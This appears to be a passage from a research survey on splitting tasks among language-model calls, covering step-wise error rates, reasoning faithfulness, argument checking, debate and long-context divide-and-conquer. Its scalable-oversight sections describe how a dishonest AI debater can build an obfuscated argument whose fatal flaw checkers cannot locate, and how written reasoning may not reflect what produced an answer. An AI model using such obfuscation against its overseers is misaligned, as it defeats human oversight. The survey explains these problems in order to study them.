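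Theory offers little help with errors of this kind. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts the mathematics of error-correcting codes to systems in which some agents solve parts of a task and others check them. Its results cover workers that return nothing usable, but not answers that are confidently wrong or failures that occur together. MAKER throws out suspect answers, which turns some wrong votes into missing ones. Missing votes are easier to deal with because each takes only one more call to replace, while a wrong vote has to be outvoted. For the errors that remain, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

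### The same puzzle in one long response

Models that write out the whole solution in a single response fail much earlier. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models hadn't run out of space for their output. They also began to write less reasoning near the point of collapse.

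Some of this collapse is accumulated error. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the same accuracy would give a success rate of 3% with nine disks and 0.1% with ten. On a graph, this would look like a sudden loss of ability even though accuracy per move stayed the same.

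But a constant error rate does not fully explain these failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than a hundred correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. In a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, it made about four correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

Supplying the procedure did not help these models either, so it can't fully explain MAKER's success. MAKER's workers also voted, and they started each move with a fresh context and an explicit list of where every disk was. The single models had to list the moves and track the disks themselves. Nobody has tested these changes one at a time on the same model, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Abbe and colleagues found earlier that small transformers could handle longer problems once they saw only the question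 and the latest state, which suggests that the fresh context matters.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test measured the wrong thing, because each Hanoi move is a trivial decision and a long solution need not be difficult. In its preliminary tests, several models were asked for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that they wanted to know whether models can carry out the steps themselves.

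*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the further objection that some of the original puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted the river-crossing results to fewer than six pairs of travellers, but they note that the models mostly fail even with three pairs.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also studied models that had a correct plan to follow. According to Meyerson and colleagues, Sinha's team found that models still fail when the plan has many steps, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. Because errors multiply, even a small gain in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a model can complete. For example, a gain of less than one percentage point raises the length from 69 steps to 693.

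### When the error rate itself grows

The calculations so far assume that step 500 is no harder than step 5. *The Deterministic Horizon* presents evidence that later steps within one long response are less reliable. In its main test, a model must list a series of swaps between neighbours that puts a row of up to 16 items in a required order. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten swaps, 34% of those that needed thirty and under 10% of those that needed more than fifty. The "horizon" of the title is the number of swaps at which accuracy falls to 50%. It was between 19 and 31 for the twelve models in the study, all from 2025 or earlier.

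The researchers describe the error at step $d$ as a constant plus an amount that grows with each step:

$$\varepsilon(d) = \varepsilon_0 + g\,d$$

Adding up these errors gives an upper limit on the chance of getting through $d$ steps without a mistake, approximately

$$P(\text{no error}) \le e^{-\varepsilon_0 d \,-\, g d^2/2}$$

With the values used for GPT-4o, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $g = 0.001$, the error rate starts at about 2% and doubles by step 20. The limit for 50% reliability is then about 22 steps, compared with about 35 if the error rate stayed at 2%. For 95% reliability, the limit is only two steps.

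The formula fits the results well, but the researchers chose its numbers to fit them. The puzzle requires a model to find the swaps as well as keep track of the row, and finding them gets harder as more are needed. More direct evidence comes from comparing the arrangements a model wrote down with those its own swaps would have produced. The overlap, where 1 means the two sets are identical, fell from 0.83 at five steps to 0.04 at fifty, so the models did lose track of the row.

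Why models lose track is less certain. The researchers attribute it to limited attention, and they found that accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out. But they estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They also trained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 worked solutions of the right length, which improved its score by 0.9 percentage points. They take this to suggest a built-in limit, though they accept that a larger model or more examples might do better.

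A tool helped far more than any change to the prompt. On puzzles that needed more than twenty swaps, the models solved 17–42% unaided and 76–94% with a search program. Telling them the correct number of swaps added about six points, and encouraging them to reason for longer added about one. But the program solved the puzzle exactly, so the model only had to pass on the problem and copy back the answer. The remaining failures came from mistakes in those two steps. The gain from the program is therefore the most that a tool could contribute.

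MAKER addresses both parts of the error formula. Starting each move with a fresh context should stop errors from growing with task length, and voting reduces the constant part. But when a task has an exact rule, as Hanoi does, a program is cheaper and more reliable than three million model calls. Voting is more useful for steps that need a language model but still have one right answer, such as deciding whether each lease in a large archive allows subletting. Results on Hanoi are a poor guide to how well voting would work there, because every vote on an unclear clause is affected by the same ambiguity, so the errors would probably be more alike.

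## What checking every piece does and does not establish

Anyone who knows the rules can check a move in the Tower of Hanoi at a glance, but other work takes much longer to judge. Rating a summary of a novel, for example, requires reading the novel first. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising work that people can't easily judge directly. One of the main proposals is to split the work until each piece is small enough for a person to check. The overseer then has to decide how far approving every piece justifies trusting the whole.

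### A novel in two hundred pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried this approach on fiction in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their labellers, the people who wrote and rated summaries, needed more than twelve hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of ten to thirteen of these summaries, and continued until a single summary remained, usually after three rounds of merging. Along with each passage, the model received as many of the earlier summaries as would fit.

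Every task in this tree involves a short text and a shorter summary, so a labeller could give feedback on any of them within minutes. Reading and summarising a whole book took over fifty times as long as one of these tasks. Labellers wrote examples for the model to imitate and chose the better of two summaries, and the team then trained the model to produce the kind of summary the labellers preferred. The tree also makes some errors easier to find, because a person can trace a doubtful statement in the final summary back to its source passage.

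Labellers read 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data, and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single stage of the tree.

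Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to errors that accumulate from level to level. The labellers compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which at the upper levels was other summaries. An accurate summary of a mistaken summary therefore earned a good rating. The team would have preferred to let labellers consult the book, with the lower summaries as an aid, but the model's short context made this impractical.

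A local check can miss mistakes even at the lowest level. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. A checker who sees the same passage has little reason to object. Information can also be lost when every summary is accurate. Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they form a main theme of the book. Wu and colleagues add that their summaries often read like lists of events, and labellers complained that one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

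Current models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer have to split it to fit it in, but a person who wants to check a summary of it still needs twelve hours to read the book.

### Whether the steps produced the answer

Checking steps also helps only if the model used them to reach its answer. If the model produced its answer some other way and wrote a plausible argument afterwards, someone who approves every line has learned little about where the answer came from. *Faithfulness* is how accurately written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

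*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of reasoning, using a model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned freely. In the second method, it wrote sub-questions and answered them one after another in the same context. In *factored decomposition*, separate calls to the model answered the sub-questions without the original question in their context, and a final call used their answers to choose among the options. If the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, one call returns 1996, another returns 2004, and the final call compares them.

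Nobody can directly observe what produced a model's answer, so the team used indirect tests. In one, they inserted a mistake into a step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often its final answer changed. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably isn't relying on its steps. In another, the user said they believed a particular wrong answer was correct. The written reasoning never mentioned this hint, so if the hint made the model less accurate, it influenced the answer in a way that a reader of the reasoning could not have seen.

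| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the steps | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

These are averages over 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. A model that saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning was right 79.7% of the time, so by isolating sub-questions, factored decomposition lost two-thirds of the improvement from chain of thought. Some of the sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them after failing to get an answer.

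When the model wrote and answered sub-questions in a single context, it depended more on its steps than with ordinary chain of thought, but the hint also reduced its accuracy more. The hint was still in its context while it answered each sub-question. Isolated workers didn't see the hint unless a sub-question repeated it. The hint still lowered accuracy by 9.2 points with isolated workers, probably through splitting and merging, when the model had the whole question in its context. A subtler bias, in which the correct option in every worked example was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods.

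Faithful steps can still be wrong. A step is worth checking because the answer depends on it, but that dependence also makes a mistake the checker misses more likely to change the answer. These results come from one model, which received instructions and examples but no special training in decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues are unsure how such training would affect the trade-off, and the figures may not hold for reasoning models.

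### One step of an argument about a film

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research non-profit Ought tested whether people can check an argument when each sees only a small part of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the case. None of the judges read the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

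Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. They had about four steps each, and at least four people judged every step. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the most favourable scoring rule accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so 34 of the 49 verdicts were correct.

That rule needs some caution because Ought chose it after seeing the results. It was also unusual: a step passed if almost the most sceptical judge gave it more than a 23% chance of being true. Judges disagreed so much about the same step that the choice of rule made a large difference. Under another rule, a step passed if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false. The system then accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones, so 28 verdicts were correct, compared with 25 if it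 had rejected every claim.

The judges caught some bad steps. Nine of the false claims had a step that at least a quarter of its judges rated below about 25%, compared with one of the true claims. The judges were much worse at noticing missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false claims that got through. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Both could be true even though the reviewer was actually welcoming the spread of the film's artistic view of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so could not point out this gap.

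In other cases, the quotations were misleading without the rest of the review. One claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Elsewhere, the review makes clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate. If $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the whole review, Ought describes such cases as

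$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

A judge who considers the claim more likely than not is reasoning correctly from the quotation, but the evidence against the claim may be spread over a 5,000-character review, and often no 200-character quotation could convey it. The same problem affected true claims. A critic can recommend a film over a long paragraph without any single sentence of praise, which makes it hard to support the claim that the review is positive. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments also contributed to eight of the twelve wrongful rejections, so the splitting was not the only cause. Ought expected larger arguments and rebuttals in the expert's own words to help, but had not yet tested either.

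### Twenty steps at 95 per cent

Ought's rule accepts an argument if its weakest step is good enough, but small chances of error add up over many steps. If an argument needs all of its twenty steps, each step is 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 36%.

Independence is an assumption about how the errors are related, and with other assumptions the result can be very different.

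| How the errors are related | Chance that each step is right | Chance that all twenty are right |
|---|---|---|
| Either all the steps are wrong or none is | 95% | 95% |
| The errors are independent | 95% | 36% |
| Exactly one step is wrong, and it could be any of them | 95% | 0% |

A perfectly calibrated checker would give every step the same rating in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an overseer has to know how the errors depend on each other, and checkers who each see only one step can't provide that information. A conclusion may still be true when a step is wrong, either by chance or because several independent lines of evidence support it, but someone who relies on the argument has no reason to expect either.

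### A majority for every premise

Several checkers can vote on each step, as in MAKER, but the results of their votes may contradict each other. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces this problem to the "doctrinal paradox", described by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager and generalised by the philosopher Philip Pettit as the *discursive dilemma*. In the usual example, three judges hear a contract case. The law holds the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

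| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly to their own view of the facts. A majority accepts each premise, yet a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The votes on the premises don't record that a different majority accepted each one. A system that collected votes on each premise separately and then applied the law would find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges who considered the whole case disagree.

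*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proved that this problem extends beyond simple majority voting. No voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions such as these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each voter, gives all voters equal weight, and decides every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question.

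The theorem doesn't apply if the voters can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no (List, 2002, *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*). With an odd number of voters, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose opinions are consistent. The three judges can't line up this way. Judge 1 would have to stand in the middle to keep the yes votes on each premise together, but that puts the only vote for liability between two votes against it.

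A court can also avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises, or only on the conclusion. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time and all errors are independent. If the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 61% of the time and voting on the conclusion 49%. If the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it, the figures are 83% and 89%. Voting on the premises finds more true conclusions but also approves more false ones (17% instead of 11% in the second case). An overseer who mainly wants to avoid approving false conclusions should prefer a vote on the whole case, but this requires voters who can judge all of it.

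### A flaw that nobody can find

The problem is worse if someone builds an argument to mislead the checkers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that each would expose the other's mistakes. In a recursive version, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can settle the dispute. A debate about a large change to a program might narrow to which version of a library the production system uses, which the judge can check without reading the program.

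This works only if the opponent can tell which subclaim is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that in debates with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no solution to this *obfuscated arguments* problem and thought it might also limit amplification, a related scheme in which a person answers hard questions with the help of many assistants.

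For example, let $x$ be the product of two very large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that $x$ is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of $x$ into twenty intervals, and asserts of each that it contains no factor. One of these twenty assertions is false. Both debaters know that there is an error, but neither can say where. Each time the opponent guesses an interval, the dishonest debater divides it into twenty smaller ones. After five rounds, the opponent has a one in 3.2 million chance of having chosen the interval that contains a factor every time.

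This is the bottom row of the table of twenty steps, where every step is 95% likely to be right and the conclusion is certainly false. If the judge rejected every argument in which the opponent suspected an error but couldn't find it, the opponent could defeat sound arguments by claiming to suspect one. In this example, the judge could use the Miller–Rabin test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut.

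### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. One debater, the *prover*, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In each round, the software compares the probability the estimator gave a claim with the one implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. In the last round, it compares the estimate with a person's judgement. The prover gains from a discrepancy only if it correctly predicted the direction.

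In the prime number example, the estimator can run the fast test and give the claim that $x$ is prime a probability of zero. It can then assume that exactly one of the twenty intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be that one, which gives each interval a 95% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent, since an argument with exactly one wrong step cannot be entirely right. Whichever interval the prover picks, it probably contains no factor, so the 95% estimate is off by only five percentage points. After another round of twenty, the error is a quarter of a point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing, even though the estimator never has to find the factor.

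An honest prover needs some protection too, because an estimator could defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on each of its many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is *stable*. Suppose that no subclaim has more than a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, however the errors are related,

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

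An argument that needs all twenty of its steps has $\rho = 20$. If each step has a 5% chance of error, the conclusion's chance of being wrong could be as high as 100%. By contrast, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is only that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho = 4$. If each study has a 5% chance of error, the claim's chance of being wrong is at most 20%.

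The main theorem shows that a prover can win by being honest, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every sub-question correctly and find a stable way to split the claim. It also shows that an estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a dishonest prover's gains low on average, even if the argument is obfuscated and unstable. But a prover loses if the only argument it can find is sound but unstable. Long mathematical proofs are an example, since they may fail if any line is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for these and reserving debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

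The guarantee applies to average rewards in training, so individual debates can still end in a wrong verdict. The bound on the extra computation the estimator may need also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, $q$, because it contains the factor $2^{3q}$. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion billion for twenty. A simple pattern like the one in the prime number example needs far less computation, but the general guarantee is practical only for splits into a few subclaims.

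The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one, because it repeatedly corrects the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Training would have to find a similar estimator by other means, and the paper leaves experiments with language models to future work. An early version of the paper contained an error in the definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 revision has the corrected proof.

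The theorem also assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an unsolved problem. Ought's judges often disagreed when judging a single subclaim and a few quotations. If a debate about the activist film ended with the words "rich kids", a judge who thought they meant schoolchildren would reward the wrong side.

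## What is lost when parts are solved separately and merged

A judge who sees only two quotations from a film review can misjudge a claim because the rest of the review is missing. Workers who each solve part of a problem can lack context in the same way, and merging their answers can introduce further errors. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to account for these losses when software cuts a long text into pieces. One worker reads each piece and sends a note to a manager, the model call that merges the notes into an answer.

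### Three ratios

Let $S$ be the score of an answer and $y^*$ the right answer. Let $a^*$ be the best notes the workers could send in the required form, and $\hat a$ the notes they actually send. Finally, let $h^*$ be the best possible way of merging the notes and $h$ the manager's actual way. The share of the score that the system keeps is then

$$\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(y^*)}=\underbrace{\frac{S(h^*(a^*))}{S(y^*)}}_{\rho_{\text{split}}}\times\underbrace{\frac{S(h(a^*))}{S(h^*(a^*))}}_{\rho_{\text{merge}}}\times\underbrace{\frac{S(h(\hat a))}{S(h(a^*))}}_{\rho_{\text{work}}}$$

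The ratio $\rho_{\text{split}}$ is what survives the split when the workers and the manager are both perfect. It falls below 1 if the notes leave out something the answer needs. $\rho_{\text{merge}}$ is what the real manager preserves when the notes are perfect, and $\rho_{\text{work}}$ is what remains after the workers' own mistakes. With the loss $L$ defined as $-\ln\rho$, the product becomes a sum:

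$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{split}} + L_{\text{merge}} + L_{\text{work}}$$

For example, if the ratios are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the system keeps 68% of the score, and the losses are 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.051 = 0.380. Better workers and a better manager could raise the result to at most 90%.

The equation holds for any scores above zero, because the middle terms cancel. On right-or-wrong questions, where a single score can be zero, it applies only to averages. The equation classifies losses but doesn't predict them. Nobody has an ideal manager to compare with, so Xu and colleagues estimated the ratios indirectly, from how scores changed with the size of the pieces.

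### Asking the parts the wrong question

Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list, and software gives {1, 9} to one worker and {2, 7} to another. If the software asks each worker for the second smallest number in its piece, they return 9 and 7. Both answers are correct, but the second smallest number in the whole list is 2, which the manager can't recover from 9 and 7. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the manager can find the answer from 1, 9, 2 and 7. The workers return every number here, but the same instruction works for pieces of a thousand numbers, because a number that is third smallest in its own piece can't be second smallest overall.

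The loss came from the software's instructions to the workers, and the right instructions depend on the question. To find the tenth smallest number, the manager needs only the ten smallest numbers from each piece. To find the median, the manager may need notes containing the entire list, because any number in any piece might be the answer. The notes can be shorter if the manager can ask further questions, such as how many numbers in each piece are below 50.

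Xu and colleagues had a model, called the planner, write the instructions for the workers and the manager. It correctly turned "2nd smallest" into "two smallest". But in another published example, which asked how people most likely plan to dress for a graduation and gave four options, the planner told each worker to report on only one option. Anything in a worker's piece about the other three was lost.

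On number-finding and multiple-choice questions, the planner's instructions still scored better than giving every worker the original question. The researchers count this as an improvement in merging, but the planner rewrote the workers' instructions as well as the manager's. By the researchers' own definitions, a change in what the notes contain belongs to $\rho_{\text{split}}$.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

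The main experiment split texts of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The six tasks were looking up a value in a long list of random pairs, finding the $k$th largest or smallest number, answering questions with and without multiple-choice options, summarising, and inferring the name of a masked character from dialogue. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-72B. For two of them, the published scores allow a comparison between one pass over the whole text and the best-scoring piece size.

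| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Finding a number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Questions, free answer | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Questions, multiple choice | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarising | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Naming the character | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

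Choosing the best piece size after seeing the results slightly inflates the split system's scores, but most of the gains are too large for that to explain. When the task was to look up a value, splitting helped both of these models a great deal compared with a single pass, while GPT-4o scored 1.00 without splitting. Xu and colleagues describe this as a task on which splitting makes no difference, but that is true only of piece size, since scores were between 0.88 and 1.00 at every size.

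Splitting helps because models get less accurate as the text gets longer. GPT-4o mini found the right number 71% of the time in 1,000 tokens and 11% of the time in 128,000. Even GPT-4o fell from 67% to 33%, so both weaker models beat it once they worked on the text in pieces. If the planner asked for the right numbers every time, the split itself lost nothing here, and the remaining errors came from the workers and the manager.

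The results differed on the character task, where Llama named 4% of the characters correctly with pieces of 1,000 tokens, 17% with pieces of 64,000 and 18% with the whole text. The masked speaker might mention a brother in one scene, and someone else might name that brother's sister thousands of lines away. The worker with the first scene can't name the speaker, and the worker with the second has no reason to report the family connection. However, the models rarely got the name right even with the whole script, so this task is stronger evidence that splitting the text lowers accuracy than of how much accuracy is lost.

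Searching for relevant passages and giving the model only those was not a good substitute. It raised Llama's score for looking up a value from 0.15 to about 0.8, but lowered its score on free-answer questions from 0.56 to 0.38 at best. A search can find a named item more easily than evidence scattered through a story.

Xu and colleagues also argue that splitting a text must outperform processing it in a single pass once the text is long enough. They assume that the loss from a single pass grows faster than the length of the text, while each extra piece adds at most a fixed loss. Their number-finding results only partly support the first assumption. When the text doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the loss grew by a factor of 2.2 for GPT-4o mini and 2.6 for Llama 70B, but only 1.8 for GPT-4o. Outperforming a single pass may also mean little, since a fixed loss for every piece still allows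 the split system's score to shrink exponentially as the text grows.

### Where to cut

Cutting a text into pieces can split one event in two, so that it is counted twice when the results are merged. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives an example from a film script, where the question is whether a character called Sasha went to a café more than three times. One scene shows her approaching the café, and the next, which falls in a different piece, shows her eating there. The model, Gemma 4 31B, correctly counted these scenes as one visit, for a total of four. A manager that only added up the scenes reported from each piece would have counted five. The answer would still have been yes, but the exact count would have been wrong.

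Letting neighbouring pieces overlap made little difference to most scores when Xu and colleagues tried it as a remedy, using Llama 70B and an overlap of 1,000 tokens. With pieces of 16,000 tokens, the score for free-answer questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, the score for summarising rose from 0.24 to 0.25, and the score for naming the character stayed at 0.07. Overlap can repair a scene cut in half, but it can't connect scenes that are far apart, and it gives the manager duplicate reports to sort out.

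The size of the pieces mattered more. On free-answer questions, Llama scored 0.44 with pieces of 1,000 tokens, 0.63 with 16,000 and 0.41 with 64,000. Testing every size on every document takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tried each size on a few randomly chosen documents and kept the one with the best average. Five documents per size were enough to match the best score from the full search for all three models tested on these questions. For summaries, Llama scored 0.24 with the size chosen from five documents and reached the best possible score, 0.28, with ten. The method requires documents with known answers. It works best when confusion over long text is the main source of error, because scores then tend to rise and fall smoothly with piece size.

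### Newer models

All five models date from 2024. Newer models still have trouble with long texts, though the evidence comes mostly from other tasks. In the *Oolong* benchmark (2025), the answer depends on almost every line of the input. As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 to 62.4 and GPT-5's from 85.6 to 46.4.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose how to split the text. They put the text in a programming environment, where the model writes code to inspect parts of it, send pieces to other model calls and store the results. This raised GPT-5's score from 44 to 56 on 50 Oolong questions with about 131,000 tokens of text. On 20 questions that require comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text, the score rose from 0.1 to 58.

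Splitting helped so much on the pair questions, despite their strong cross-part dependence, because a worker can classify one entry without seeing the others, and a program can then compare all the classifications exactly. A short label holds everything that matters about an entry, whereas nobody knows in advance which detail of a film scene will identify a speaker. Part of the gain came from the programming. Without calls to other models, GPT-5 still scored 44 on the pair questions, though only 36 on the original ones.

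When the parts are harder to separate, the choice of split can determine the result. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on reasoning problems with interdependent parts. When the model had to divide the problems itself, its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 on mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 on computer science, although it improved greatly on logic and chess. With hints on how to divide the problems, its score rose to 32.0 on mathematics and 46.0 on computer science. The model and its tools did not change, so the poor results without hints came largely from how it divided the work.

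Other results are more mixed. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares earlier scores on an Oolong test set. GPT-5 scored 59.2 with the whole document, the recursive method scored 64.4, and a coding agent that used neither recursion nor a search tool scored 71.8. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats some of the recursive experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, long delays and badly formatted answers.

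A crude rule for merging answers can undo the benefit of a capable model. In *ChunkRank* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions from pieces of a document, and the software kept the first non-empty answer. Results were about the same as with the whole document when a question needed one fact, but when it required linking several facts, the score was 34.6 with splitting and 55.1 with the whole document. These documents averaged only about 1,300 tokens and the researchers split them deliberately, so the test measures the harm of separating linked facts without the usual benefit of shortening a long text.

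### What irrelevant text costs

A model can also do worse on one part of a task when everything is kept together, even if the text fits easily into its context window. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems in different contexts: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, together with an unrelated problem, and after an earlier exchange about another problem. The table gives accuracy on 400 olympiad-level math problems.

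| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.0% |

The models identified the plays as irrelevant in their reasoning, but that reasoning was still 14% to 51% shorter. Shorter reasoning did not always do harm. In the most extreme case, Gemini wrote 74% less on a set of science questions after an earlier exchange, but its accuracy fell by less than a point. When the researchers ran a sample of the olympiad problems many times, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard ones.

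Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model found a first answer, when it normally checks its work. To test whether the surrounding context caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. With only the problem in front of the reasoning, the model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text added before the same reasoning, it stopped 46% of the time and expressed more confidence in its partial solutions.

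When Shakespeare's text preceded the problem, asking for maximum effort raised accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen3.5 and 3.9 for Gemma but lowered it by 2.2 for gpt-oss, and the reasoning remained much shorter than for the problem alone. The team also trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples padded with irrelevant text. The model went back to reasoning at nearly full length and writing as many checks as before, but the checks were evidently less effective, since its accuracy after 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation was still 89.8%, compared with 96.1% for the problem alone.

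The surrounding text was artificial, and the researchers did not test text that helps with the problem. Mathematical lemmas with no known bearing on the problem did about as much harm as text from Shakespeare. If the effect extends to ordinary work, isolating context has a benefit that larger context windows won't remove. Isolating a worker can raise $\rho_{\text{work}}$ while lowering $\rho_{\text{split}}$, and the net effect depends on how much of the missing text the worker needed.

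### Claims cut out of their sentences

Automated fact-checking involves the same trade-off in much shorter texts. A common method splits a passage into separate claims, looks up evidence for each, has a model judge whether the evidence supports it, and merges the verdicts. Splitting is useful because, as *CREDENCE* (2026) points out, strong evidence for two of a sentence's three assertions can obscure a contradiction of the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when the system failed to split a statement with several parts, the checker sometimes accepted it on partial evidence.

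A claim can lose its meaning when software takes it out of its sentence. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a passage saying that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, "will depend on a variety of factors", including its performance in combat. One splitting method, FactScore, produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't identify the aircraft or what the factor affects. Another method, VeriScore, keeps only claims it classifies as checkable, and it left out the statement about success.

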